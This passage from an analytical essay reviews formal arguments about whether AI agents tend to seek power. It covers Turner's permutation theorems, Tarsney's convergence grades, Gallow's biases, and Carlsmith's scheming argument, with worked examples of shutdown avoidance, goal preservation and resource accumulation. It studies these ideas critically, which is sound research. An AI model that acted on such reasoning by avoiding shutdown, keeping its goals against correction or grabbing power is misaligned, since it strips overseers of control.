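Once we have settled on the states, we still have to decide how likely each permutation is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their definition of "most" gives every member of an orbit the same weight, although people may be more likely to specify some members than others. In their discussion they add that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, a fact the count leaves out. They also warn that it may be hard to find the permutations that don't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

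Thorstad takes this point much further. In the small environment, he describes an agent that values shutdown at 3, each of the two states at the end of the left side at 2, each of the two at the end of the right side at 1, and everything else at 0. This agent will shut itself down. If the value of shutdown were swapped with that of a state on the left or right, the agent would go that way instead. But it acts on the values it has, and it has no reason to care what it would have done with others, so Thorstad calls facts about permutations "motivationally inert."

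*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) considers two readings of the claim that most permutations favor some action. One is that it describes how a particular agent will decide. On this reading, an agent that is unsure about its rewards already accounts for that uncertainty when it calculates expected reward, so the permutations give it nothing more to consider.

Or we could read it as a claim that a slightly different design or training environment would have given the agent a permuted version of its values. If we train many such agents, we should then expect many of them to avoid shutdown. The count would be useful for prediction, but only if values really are that easy to permute.

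Thorstad doubts that they are. He imagines having the chance to help an old lady across the street or to rob her, and says he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. He doesn't believe that different parents and a different upbringing could easily have reversed the two values. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, helping her is best in only 6 of the 24 permutations, and adding more crimes lowers the fraction further. But a longer list doesn't make him much more likely to commit a crime. He thinks the same is true of a superintelligent agent, which could reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, even with imperfect training data and an imperfect capacity for moral learning.

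The example shows that counting permutations can be a very poor way to judge which values are likely. But it relies on our knowledge that ordinary upbringings usually produce people who don't rob old ladies. The dispute is about whether AI training is as reliable, and a comparison with people can't settle that.

We can work out how strong the selection would have to be. Suppose there are nine places to end up besides shutdown, and that design and training are $w$ times as likely to produce a goal that ranks shutdown highest as one that ranks any other given place highest. The probability that the agent avoids shutdown is then

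$$\frac{9}{9+w}.$$

This is the Dreamland formula with $w$ in place of $m$. Making shutdown-favoring goals 91 times as likely has the same effect as dividing shutdown into 91 states, and again reduces the figure from 90 percent to 9.

Designers' choices can also make a system more likely to avoid shutdown. Nobody would buy a delivery robot that valued being switched off above everything else. If designers mostly choose goals that a system can achieve only while it is running, $w$ is less than 1, and with $w = 0.1$ the probability of avoiding shutdown is about 99 percent. Designers might instead deliberately give the system a reason to accept shutdown. Thorstad is right that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and that the theorem doesn't tell us. But knowing that designers choose carefully doesn't tell us whether 90 percent is too high or too low.

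### Weighting goals by simplicity

One way to weight goals unequally is to use a *simplicity prior*, which treats simpler goals as more likely. It gives each goal a weight of about $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the goal, so each additional bit halves the weight. This seems more realistic than equal weights, since designers don't assign rewards at random.

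In another online discussion, a participant asked whether the theorems' conclusions would survive this change. A defender of the theorems thought the numbers would change but the conclusions would be similar. For every goal that doesn't favor seeking power, the theorems provide some number $N$ of permuted goals that do. We can describe each of these by adding an instruction to permute the original goal to that goal's description. If the instruction takes only a few bits, each of the $N$ goals is only slightly less likely than the original, and together they easily outweigh it.

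The trouble is that the instruction has to specify which of the $N$ permutations to apply, and picking one item out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits. With 1,024 permutations, that is 10 bits, so each permuted goal gets at most 1/1,024 of the original's weight. All of them together then do no better than equal it. If the instruction also needs $c$ bits for everything else, the combined weight of the permuted goals, relative to the original, is

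$$N \times 2^{-(\log_2 N + c)} = 2^{-c}.$$

The number of permutations cancels out, so this argument gives the same guarantee for a majority of a million to one as for a majority of two to one.

The defender accepted the correction but suggested that, at worst, goals that favor power would be only a little less likely than the others. That would be true if $c$ were small, but the program needs a description of the whole environment to find the permutations that have the right effect. The critic argued that this takes far more than 100 bits even in a very simple environment, which leaves a guarantee of less than $2^{-100}$. The defender then retracted the claim but still expected similar results to hold in practice, with a weaker effect.

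The failure of this proof doesn't show that simple goals tend to favor shutdown, and the critic said that goals favoring power might still have more weight. "Be switched off" is a very short description of a goal, but so is "make as many paperclips as possible", and a machine with that goal has good reason to stay on. To find out which kind of goal has more weight, we would have to add up the weights of all the short descriptions on each side. Turner noted that the definition of POWER accepts any distribution over reward functions, including a simplicity prior. We could therefore do the calculation for a particular environment, but the result would depend on the prior we chose.

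### Counting arguments about training

The step from "there are more of them" to "they are more likely" also appears in a dispute about how AI training works. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticizes an argument from AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023). A *schemer* is an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can gain power later. As Belrose and Pope present the argument, a schemer could have a wide variety of goals, while a system that isn't scheming has benign ones by definition, so there are more possible schemers and training is more likely to produce one.

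An online post called *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general pattern. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get an X, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". There is no such reason with marbles in a well-shaken bag, but training repeatedly adjusts a system toward better performance, which may heavily favor one kind of result.

Critics of counting arguments often point to *overfitting*, in which a system learns its training examples but fails on new ones. Trained neural networks often do well on new cases, even though a simple count suggests that the vast majority of networks that fit the same training examples would fail on them. If counting gives the wrong answer there, we should be wary of relying on it for goals.

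In one reply, a commenter agreed that the strict version of the argument is very weak because it treats all goals as equally likely. The looser version is only that many different goals would lead to scheming, so we should give the possibility some weight. The commenter thought this was better, but still weak evidence.

Another reply is that the comparison with overfitting is doubtful. Trained networks do well on new cases partly because researchers spent years finding methods that prevent overfitting. Before they had those methods, they would have been right to expect overfitting, and according to this reply, we are still in that position with scheming.

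*Scheming AIs* itself contains a version of the criticism, warning that counting arguments can go wrong by neglecting selection during training, which might quickly overcome the "prior" that the count sets. It therefore treats the strength of selection against schemers as an especially important question. Training might select against schemers, for example, by penalizing the extra reasoning they have to do.

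Carlsmith is worried by how common schemer-like goals seem to be among possible goals, at least if scheming is a good strategy for a wide range of them. But he also feels that scheming is a rather specific explanation for a system's good performance and requires several things to be true at once.

Carlsmith's worry is conditional on scheming serving many different goals, which is itself a claim of instrumental convergence. So the argument for scheming assumes instrumental convergence and depends on how many goals it applies to. Turner and colleagues instead count permutations of a reward function, and they prove their result. Belrose and Pope's criticism doesn't affect that proof, but it does apply to anyone who infers "probably" from "most permutations" without evidence about training.

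The claim that such counts provide *no* evidence is too strong if we have some reason to think selection is weak. When the count gives odds of 9 to 1, selection has to favor the rarer outcome by a factor of more than 9 to reverse them. But the count doesn't measure how strong selection is, and in the case of overfitting, selection has been strong enough to overcome an enormous majority.

### Goals about whole histories

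The theorems also assume that an agent cares about the states it reaches. This is literally true of a typical chess program, which looks some number of moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and chooses its move accordingly. In one experiment, the program scored every position at random, and versions that looked further ahead still consistently beat versions that didn't.

This happens because the highest of many random scores is most likely to lie in the part of the game with the most positions. The program therefore steers toward positions that give it more moves, which is an advantage in real chess. Looking only one move ahead produces no such preference, because each available move leads to one random score.

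But an agent could care about the whole course of events, including what it did along the way. This example adapts one of Turner's. A screen has four white squares, and an agent presses one of four buttons at each of 50 steps. Each press changes the color of the matching square. If the agent presses button 1 at the first step, that square changes and the agent is switched off. It can keep pressing, but the screen never changes again. If it presses button 2 first, the buttons keep working.

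The number of possible results depends on what the agent cares about:

- **Only the final picture.** One picture follows shutdown. Eight can follow staying on, since 50 changes always leave an even number of squares black, and eight of the sixteen patterns have an even number.
- **The whole sequence of pictures.** One sequence follows shutdown. After pressing button 2, the agent has 49 effective presses left, so $4^{49}$ sequences can follow.
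- **The pictures and the presses.** Useless presses now count as well, so $4^{49}$ histories can follow either choice.

If the goal gives every possibility a different value, these numbers determine how often staying on is better:

| What the goal ranks | After shutdown | After staying on | Staying on is better in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final picture | 1 | 8 | 89% of permutations |
| Sequence of pictures | 1 | about $3 \times 10^{29}$ | all but about 3 in $10^{30}$ |
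| Pictures and presses | about $3 \times 10^{29}$ | about $3 \times 10^{29}$ | 50% |

The environment is the same in every row. The agent is almost certain to avoid shutdown if goals are about sequences of pictures, but if they also include the agent's own presses, we can only guess whether it will.

Turner concluded that the best behavior for a typical goal over complete histories would look like random twitching. These goals are so varied that every policy is optimal for at least one of them. One such goal assigns a utility of 1 to histories in which the agent follows the policy and 0 to all others. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function of this kind, and so does an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A.

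This is a problem for arguments that start from consistency. Omohundro predicted that self-improving systems would come to act on a single consistent set of preferences. Even if he is right, a consistent agent may have preferences over histories that give it no reason to acquire resources or stay switched on.

The usual reply is that the goals we give to machines, or that machines learn, are much simpler than most goals over histories. With 50 choices between two buttons, there are $2^{50}$ possible histories, and marking each one as good or bad would take about 140 terabytes. Designers instead write short rules, which tend to reward the same kind of event whenever it happens. A robot that gets a point for each parcel it delivers can keep earning points as long as it is running, so it has a reason to protect itself and whatever helps it make deliveries. Turner expected that goals with this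 sort of structure would usually produce instrumental convergence, but he had no theorem proving it.

But simplicity alone isn't enough. "Press button 1 every time" is a goal about the agent's own actions, and its description is very short. Turner noted that fairly short programs can make any given sequence of actions optimal. He therefore thought that a simplicity prior over complete histories would change the numbers but not bring the tendency back.

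The parcel robot has a reason to stay on because its goals are results it can bring about only while running. Never telling a lie is also a simple goal, but a machine with only that goal satisfies it perfectly when it is off. One participant in the debate suggested, as a hypothetical, that neural networks might be good at learning rules of conduct like this one and bad at learning to plan toward outcomes. If so, training on almost any reward function could produce capable systems without convergent instrumental goals.

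### Facts about the world and facts about goals

Some of the assumptions behind "most goals" are about the world, such as whether shutdown is permanent, which moves the agent can undo, and what it could still bring about after each move. We can check these assumptions without knowing what the agent wants.

Chance can matter too. A critic of the Pac-Man example pointed out that if even one ghost moves at random, a player who survives can't be certain of reaching any particular final screen, while a player who dies immediately gets one screen for sure. Because of this difference, the corollary about avoiding immediate death doesn't apply. Chance can also change how often shutdown is best, because a gamble's value is an average, and averages are less extreme than single draws. Suppose an agent can choose shutdown or one of two alternatives, and rewards are drawn uniformly at random. If both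 alternatives are certain, shutdown is best a third of the time. If each is an even gamble between two outcomes of its own, shutdown is best about 38 percent of the time.

The other assumptions are about how goals arise. They concern which differences between situations an agent cares about, how likely its design and training are to produce each arrangement of values, and whether it values results or its own conduct. We can't settle these by studying the environment. For example, in an environment with one off switch and nine other places to end up, an agent's probability of avoiding shutdown could be 90, 50 or 9 percent, depending on the goals that agents there tend to have.

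## How strong the predictions are

Tarsney assumes as little as he can about which goals are likely, and works out which predictions still follow.

### An agent with a random goal

Tarsney models the agent's situation as a decision tree, a branching diagram with a finite number of points. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random. Every path ends in one of a fixed list of at least three outcomes. A strategy for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and these probabilities together form a *lottery*. At any point in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries to choose from, and it can mix two of them by tossing a coin. The point is worth as much to the agent as the best lottery in that set.

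A *random agent* is an expected utility maximizer whose utility function comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- *Symmetry.* Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as any rearrangement of it.
- *Regularity.* Every region of the space of utility functions has some probability, so we can't rule out any kind of goal in advance.
- *Non-uniformity.* There is no chance that the agent likes all outcomes equally, because such an agent would in effect have no goal.

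When two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random. Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent or that they follow any particular distribution, because not knowing the agent's goal gives us no reason to believe either.

Suppose a rule ranks some positions above others, and a random agent chooses between two positions that the rule ranks. The rule is *weakly convergent* if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower, and *strictly convergent* if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one. Only an *absolutely convergent* rule, where the agent chooses the higher position with probability 1, guarantees crisp behavior. Each claim must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

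### Four ways to have more power

For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in four ways.

The simplest way to compare power is *inclusion*, where one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. The agent never does worse in the position with more lotteries, and for some goals the extra lottery is the best one available, so inclusion is strictly convergent.

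But the margin can be small. Suppose one door leads to a choice among nine outcomes, and a second door leads to the same nine plus a tenth. If the agent's goal gives every outcome a different value, the tenth is its favorite one time in ten. The other nine times, the doors are equally good and the agent picks at random. It therefore takes the second door with probability $0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55$. If the second door costs even a penny that the agent would rather keep, the agent will take the first door whenever it would otherwise have been indifferent, and the probability falls to at most $0.1$.

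*Interiority* is more demanding. The larger position must offer every lottery in the smaller one, and must also let the agent start from any of those lotteries and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Whatever the agent wants, it prefers some outcome to another, so it can always use such a shift to improve its prospects. Interiority is therefore absolutely convergent.

It also allows predictions when power has a price. Suppose an agent faces three outcomes with a probability of 1/3 each. In a more powerful position, it could move five percentage points from any outcome to any other, but to get there it must run some risk of ending up with the third outcome for certain. Set the agent's best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0. Its present position is worth at most 2/3, and the more powerful one adds 0.05. Even if the third outcome is the one it likes least, it will accept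 a risk $p$ whenever

$$(1-p)\left(\tfrac{2}{3}+0.05\right) > \tfrac{2}{3},$$

which holds for any $p$ below about 7 percent. So we can predict that every random agent would accept a 6 percent risk. Above 7 percent, the answer depends on its goal.

Inclusion and interiority can only compare positions that lead to the same outcomes. But if we don't know which outcomes an agent likes, our measure of power shouldn't depend on which ones it controls. Tarsney therefore defines a permuted version of each relation. In *permuted inclusion*, the larger position has to offer only a relabeled copy of the smaller one's lotteries, plus at least one more lottery. This resembles the copies that Turner and colleagues use, and it yields a similarly modest result, weak convergence.

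Tarsney gives an example in which the extra lottery makes no difference. Going up gives three outcomes the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into one of the two available from going down, so going down gives more power in the permuted sense. But the third outcome has probability 1/6 whatever the agent does, so agents that prefer the first outcome to the second go up and those that prefer the second go down. The two groups are equally likely.

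*Permuted interiority* requires the more powerful option to include a relabeled copy of the other option, with some freedom to adjust the copy's probabilities in any direction. This is enough for strict convergence, but the convergence isn't absolute, because an agent may prefer the original to the copy. Suppose the first option gives three outcomes probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The second, more powerful option gives them probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and lets the agent move five percentage points between any two outcomes. If the utilities are independent uniform draws, the agent takes the second option about 54 percent of the time.

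| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Everything the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Everything the other offers, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabeled copy of what the other offers, and more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A relabeled copy, with room to spare in every direction | Strict |

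### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney thinks these relations cover several of the goals others have proposed as convergent. A destroyed agent can no longer act, so it has only one lottery available. If it survives, it could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it could usually get others too. Survival is therefore superior by inclusion, and typically by interiority as well.

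The case for information is a version of Good's theorem, which holds that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximizes it. Suppose a prize is behind the left door with probability 0.6 and behind the right door with probability 0.4. An agent that has to guess can get the prize with any probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If it can look first, it can get the prize with any probability between 0 and 1. Looking is therefore equally useful to an agent that wants the prize and to one that wants to avoid it. At worst, information is useless and the agent ignores it, so the only general guarantee is that information doesn't shrink the set of lotteries the agent can choose from.

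Money, energy and computing power would give an agent interiority if they made it better at pursuing any goal. Tarsney regards this as quite an idealization. For example, money doesn't help an agent whose goal is never to have owned any.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), objects to results like these on the grounds that if we define power as the ability to pursue our ends without giving anything up, then of course it is useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results also bear on what agents will give up for power. He concedes that nearly every real choice closes off something, so the conditions of inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever hold exactly. Good's theorem is similar in that it assumes free information, and it is instructive even though information is hardly ever free.

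### Why no ranking covers every choice

Tarsney proves that no way of scoring positions can guarantee that, of any two, a random agent is more likely to take the one with the higher score.

With three outcomes, the proof uses two options. The first lets the agent remove one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each.

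An agent with utilities 1, 1 and 0 gets 1 from the first option, by removing the outcome it dislikes, and 4/5 from the second. An agent with utilities 1, 0 and 0 gets 1/2 from the first option and 3/5 from the second. Nearly all agents in a symmetric distribution can resemble the first agent, or nearly all can resemble the second, so any ranking that puts one option above the other is wrong for some symmetric distribution.

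Tarsney considers a score that averages, over all sets of outcomes, the highest probability with which the agent could bring about some member of the set. The first option scores about 0.69 and the second 0.65, but agents that care about only one outcome still choose the second.

If we do make an assumption about where goals come from, we can calculate a probability. Set the agent's best outcome at 1, its worst at 0 and the middle one at $m$. The first option is worth $(1+m)/2$ and the second $(3+m)/5$, so the agent prefers the first when

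$$\frac{1+m}{2} > \frac{3+m}{5}, \quad\text{that is, when } m > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

If the three utilities are independent uniform draws, the middle one is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two. So $m$ exceeds 1/3 with probability 2/3, and that is the probability that the agent takes the first option. Other assumptions give other answers:

| How utilities arise | Probability of taking the first option |
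|---|---|
| Nearly always two good outcomes and one bad | Close to 100% |
| Independent draws, mostly good with a few much worse (a reversed exponential curve) | 80% |
| Independent draws from a normal curve | 68% |
| Independent uniform draws | 67% |
| Independent draws, mostly poor with a few much better (an exponential curve) | 50% |
| Nearly always one good outcome and two bad | Close to 0% |

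Tarsney describes the agents at the top as easy to please and those at the bottom as hard to please. Easy-to-please agents mainly want to guard against a few disasters, while hard-to-please agents want a better chance at a few very good outcomes. These aims call for different kinds of power, and we can't say which is greater without knowing something about the agent's goals.

### Near-absolute power

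Tarsney argues that this gap matters less when an agent has a chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is worth more to any agent. Real agents are unlikely to achieve it, but an agent that wants absolute power should want something close to it almost as much, because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries.

Suppose an agent could bring about any outcome it liked with probability 0.99. This near-absolute power is worth at least 0.99 on the same scale, while the option of raising one outcome's probability to 3/5 is worth at most 4/5. Every random agent would therefore prefer the power, whatever its goal. To get it instead of the other option, every agent would accept up to a 19 percent risk of its worst outcome, and agents with only one good outcome would accept up to a 39 percent risk.

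The prediction is less secure when the alternative is the option to remove an outcome. That option is worth more than 0.99 to an agent if $m$ is above 0.98. With independent uniform utilities, $m$ is that high for 2 percent of agents, so at least 98 percent would choose near-absolute power. But if most goals had two almost equally good outcomes, most agents might decline near-absolute power, because they could already rule out the one outcome they disliked.

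So near-absolute power makes behavior crisp when the alternative is poor by the agent's own standards. Tarsney similarly expects a strong temptation to seek power unless the agent's prospects are already very good or seeking power has serious drawbacks. In a world like the present one, even the most powerful people can't come close to controlling everything, and pursuing power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. He thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence in such a world.

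An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself, and this dislike could be strong enough to outweigh any benefit. If we allow for this, no goal is absolutely convergent. Tarsney suggests that the weaker grades could still hold, since an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think it dislikes seeking power rather than enjoys it. He also points out that a prediction doesn't need to be crisp to be alarming. A 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

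### Gallow's three biases

Gallow models ignorance differently and reaches a more skeptical conclusion. His agent has desires about whole *worlds*, which are complete ways things could go, including what the agent does. He assumes that we assign every world the same expected desirability for the agent, that we think each is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it, and that we learn nothing about how much the agent likes some worlds from how much it likes others. Tarsney makes neither of the last two assumptions.

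It follows that if two acts have different expected consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. Flipping any set of desires around the average makes the best world the worst and reverses the agent's preference between the two acts. The flipped desires are just as likely as the originals.

In a one-off decision, no act can have a probability above 50 percent, because the agent chooses an act only if it beats every alternative, and it beats any single alternative only half the time. Gallow also proves that if there are $n$ acts, each has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 25 percent for three acts and 12.5 percent for four.

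Gallow therefore uses a low threshold for convergence. An agent has a *bias* toward an act if it chooses that act with a probability above $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of acts available. With 20 acts, a probability of 6 percent is enough. Gallow notes that people who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to pick 500,000,000.

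He finds three biases, and the first is toward acts that *leave less to chance*. For this result he assumes that the desirability of each world is an independent draw from the same normal curve. An act's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averaging over many worlds makes extreme values less likely. If an act leads to world $i$ with probability $p_i$, the spread of its possible expected utilities is proportional to

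$$\sqrt{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots}$$

The spread is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for an even gamble between two worlds, and 0.5 for an even gamble among four. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be the best available act, and more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, their probabilities of being the best are about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

He doubts that this bias favors the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that makes itself smarter may be less able to foresee its own later choices, so the bias could count against self-improvement. It also doesn't clearly favor getting rid of people. A world without them might be more predictable, but whether an attempt to remove them succeeded would depend on how they responded.

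The second bias is toward keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between $a$ and $b$, and can first adopt new desires that would make it choose $a$. It could end up in one of three worlds: it keeps its desires and gets $a$, keeps them and gets $b$, or changes them and gets $a$. Each is equally likely to be its favorite, and it keeps its desires in two of the three, so it keeps them with probability 2/3. Gallow expects the same mechanism to apply in many other decisions, though not all.

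The third bias is toward acts that allow more choices later. Each day, an agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. It takes the first prize only if it likes that one best. The probability that it waits on the first day is 90 percent with ten prizes and 99 percent with a hundred. This is the same $k/(k+1)$ we get by counting the places an agent could end up. Gallow finds the bias both in agents that commit to a plan at the start and in those that decide again at each stage.

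The 50 percent ceiling therefore applies to complete plans but not to first moves. No single plan is likely, but nearly all the plans in this game start with waiting.

However, a bias toward further choices can lead an agent to risk death. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. If it can play at most twice, one plan takes the safe option immediately and two start with roulette. With normally distributed desires, the agent starts with roulette about 64 percent of the time, because in this model dying is no worse on average than any other outcome.

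This seems to conflict with Tarsney's claim that survival is superior by inclusion, but the two models define outcomes differently. In Tarsney's example, a surviving agent can get whatever lottery its destruction would have produced. In Gallow's model, the agent's death is part of the world, so a surviving agent can't bring about a world in which it died. The lotteries available if it survives therefore never overlap with those available if it dies, and neither set can include the other. The disagreement is partly about whether an agent cares how an outcome came about, as it was with goals about whole histories.

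### Single plans and kinds of plans

Gallow posted a draft of his paper online, under the title *Instrumental convergence*, and readers raised two main objections.

One reader proposed a test case in which an agent has a million steps and can improve its technology early, which lets it change the world more at each later step. The reader expected most random agents to improve their technology. Gallow replied that two of the biases he described would have opposite effects. If better technology opens up more choices, more plans will begin with improving it, which favors that step. But those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He didn't know which effect would be larger, but he was confident that a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans.

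The reader answered that we should ask whether an agent's *best* plan is likely to begin with technology, rather than compare two particular plans. A random agent is equally likely to prefer a plan that makes a million small changes or one that spends the first step on better technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. But even if any two particular plans are evenly matched in this way, nearly every agent's best plan could begin with technology. The reader added that the larger changes would still give the agent more control if we removed both biases by making everything predictable and giving the agent the same number of choices either way.

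Other readers objected to the assumption that an agent's liking for one world tells us nothing about its liking for another. We should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. One reader suggested replacing the independent draws with a distribution in which the values of similar worlds are correlated.

A small example shows that the two objections are connected. An agent starts at zero on a number line and has three steps. At the first step, it can move one place left, move one place right, or stay put and upgrade its motor. Without the upgrade, each of the remaining two steps moves it one place, and it ends at −3, −1, 1 or 3. With the upgrade, each remaining step moves it ten places, and it ends at −20, 0 or 20. Everything is predictable, and the agent has two choices at each later step whatever it does first. The probability that it upgrades depends on its goal:

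| What the agent's goal is like | Probability of upgrading |
|---|---|
| Every sequence of moves has its own independent value | 33% |
| Every final position has its own independent value | 43% |
| It wants to be near a target, equally likely to be anywhere from −20 to 20 | 45% |
| It wants to be near a target, equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to 100 | 89% |
| It wants to go as far as possible in one direction | 100% |

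The top row is closest to Gallow's model, and it gives no bias, since one in three is what we would expect from three first moves. With independent values, −3 and −1 are two separate chances of reaching something good, even though they are side by side. If the agent values neighboring positions similarly, having several close together helps less and being able to go far helps more. Even then, the upgrade is nearly certain only if what the agent wants tends to be far away.

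The even odds between any two *plans* require only that a set of desires be as likely as its mirror image. This can be true without independence, even if similar worlds have similar values. The objection about similarity instead affects the size of Gallow's biases. For example, a gamble among near-identical worlds is almost as good or as bad as a certain result, so the bias against it nearly disappears.

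In the same discussion, Gallow defended his distribution as the most natural one he could find. He was trying to be charitable to the instrumental convergence thesis, which he read in light of the idea that a superintelligence could want anything. He asked those who objected to propose a better distribution. One reader thought the only distribution that wasn't arbitrary was the one that actual training produces. Nobody can calculate that distribution from a decision tree, and Gallow ends his paper by calling for empirical work on the desires AI systems are likely to have.

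### Useful, pursued, and pursued to a catastrophic degree

Even if we could be certain that an agent would seek power, we would still need to know how much power it would seek and at whose expense. Thorstad distinguishes three claims, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. *Goal realization.* Certain things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
2. *Goal pursuit.* A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
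3. *Catastrophic goal pursuit.* They would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

The second claim is harder to show than the first because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, and a chess robot that gives weight to the law would show similar restraint. The third claim is harder still because it depends on how far agents will go. Most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank to get more, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people don't want to rule the world, and not just because they expect to fail.

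The bank example is consistent with Tarsney's theorems. An agent's utility function already includes its scruples, and an agent that has robbed a bank can no longer bring about any outcome in which it never robbed one. Robbery therefore isn't superior by inclusion, so the theorem about inclusion doesn't apply to it. Most ways of gaining great power at others' expense also rule out outcomes in this way, which limits how far the theorem can support the third claim.

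Thorstad argues that the results of Turner and colleagues don't establish the third claim either. At most, the results suggest that an agent would resist being switched off. This would make the agent harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but it gives us no reason to think that the agent would try. An agent might keep its options open so that it can best pursue a benign goal, such as saving the whales.

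The third claim also requires the agent to be badly misaligned. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. In Thorstad's view, a dangerous agent would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighed that harm.

Tarsney's argument about near-absolute power comes closest to the third claim, but one agent can have power in his sense without reducing anyone else's. In his example, friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power must at least partly limit another's. He leaves it to others to work out when seeking power would also mean disempowering other agents.

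Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the first claim is less simple than it looks. Most philosophers hold that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it *promotes* one of its goals. The obvious definition is that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this definition needs a baseline to compare that likelihood with.

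Suppose a job applicant is sure to get the job if he writes to either the head of department or the dean, and he will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees him the job, so it surely promotes his goal, yet he would be just as likely to get the job if he didn't write to the head. Sharadin concludes that promotion is always a comparison between particular acts. Writing to the head promotes the goal compared with writing to nobody, but not compared with writing to the dean.

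If this is right, it isn't enough to say that acquiring vast resources promotes almost any goal. In an example of Gallow's, an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Acquiring resources might serve its goal better than sitting idle, but not better than walking to the shop. Bostrom concludes that almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire resources to a dangerous extreme. Sharadin argues that neither probability-based accounts of promotion nor their main rivals, which explain promotion by how well an act fits a goal, support this conclusion. He adds that if such agents have this reason, it is probably very weak.

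## Resources and long horizons

An agent can often keep its options open just by avoiding irreversible actions, but to acquire resources it usually has to give something up first, such as time or energy. A shopkeeper who locks her door at night protects what she can already do. If she borrows money to open a second shop, she takes on debt now so that she can do more later. Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open, but they only conjectured that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources.

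Their theorem about the long run concerns where an agent ends up, not what it does on the way there, so it doesn't settle the conjecture. Suppose a robot can earn or spend money whenever it likes. It can reach the same long-run outcomes whether it is rich or poor today, so its POWER at $\gamma = 1$ is the same either way. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the robot will earn money today rather than next year, or that it will earn any at all if its favorite outcome is free. To predict accumulation, we need a model in which the agent uses resources to get things it wants.

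### A universe divided into regions

Most power-seeking theorems build on Turner and colleagues' model, but Thorstad notes one exception, which predates it. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model resources directly rather than counting goals or averaging over them. They ask what an agent must do if it has no interest in some part of the world.

In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. The agent has a pool of resources, and at every step it divides the pool among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. Halting requires no resources, so it is always possible. An action may use resources up, leave them intact or produce new ones. The remaining and new resources return to the pool, and this is the only way one region can affect another.

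"Resources" can mean almost anything that makes further actions possible. A technology is a resource that lets the agent turn some resources into others. We can represent space travel by stipulating that the agent's actions have no effect in a distant region until it has used the resources the journey requires.

The agent cares about the final state of the universe, and its utility is a sum over regions:

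$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i).$$

The agent chooses the best plan it can carry out. It is *indifferent* to region $i$ if $U_i$ is the same for every state of that region. Anything it does there then serves only its goals in other regions.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a *cheap lunch* if it produces something new and preserves the resources it uses. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. The formal definition is stricter than the example, because it requires every step to return what it used. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

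The main theorem concerns an agent that is indifferent to region $i$. Let $u$ be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without new resources from region $i$, and let $u'$ be what it could get from them with the resources that a cheap lunch in region $i$ would supply. The cheap lunch may use only resources that the plan for the other regions leaves free. If $u' > u$, then every optimal plan produces resources in region $i$.

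The proof is that a plan that takes nothing from the region can achieve at most $u$ elsewhere, and the agent doesn't care what state the region is in. So the plan that takes the resources is better.

A further theorem covers agents that care somewhat about the region. If $\Delta$ is the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states, the same conclusion follows when

$$u' > u + \Delta.$$

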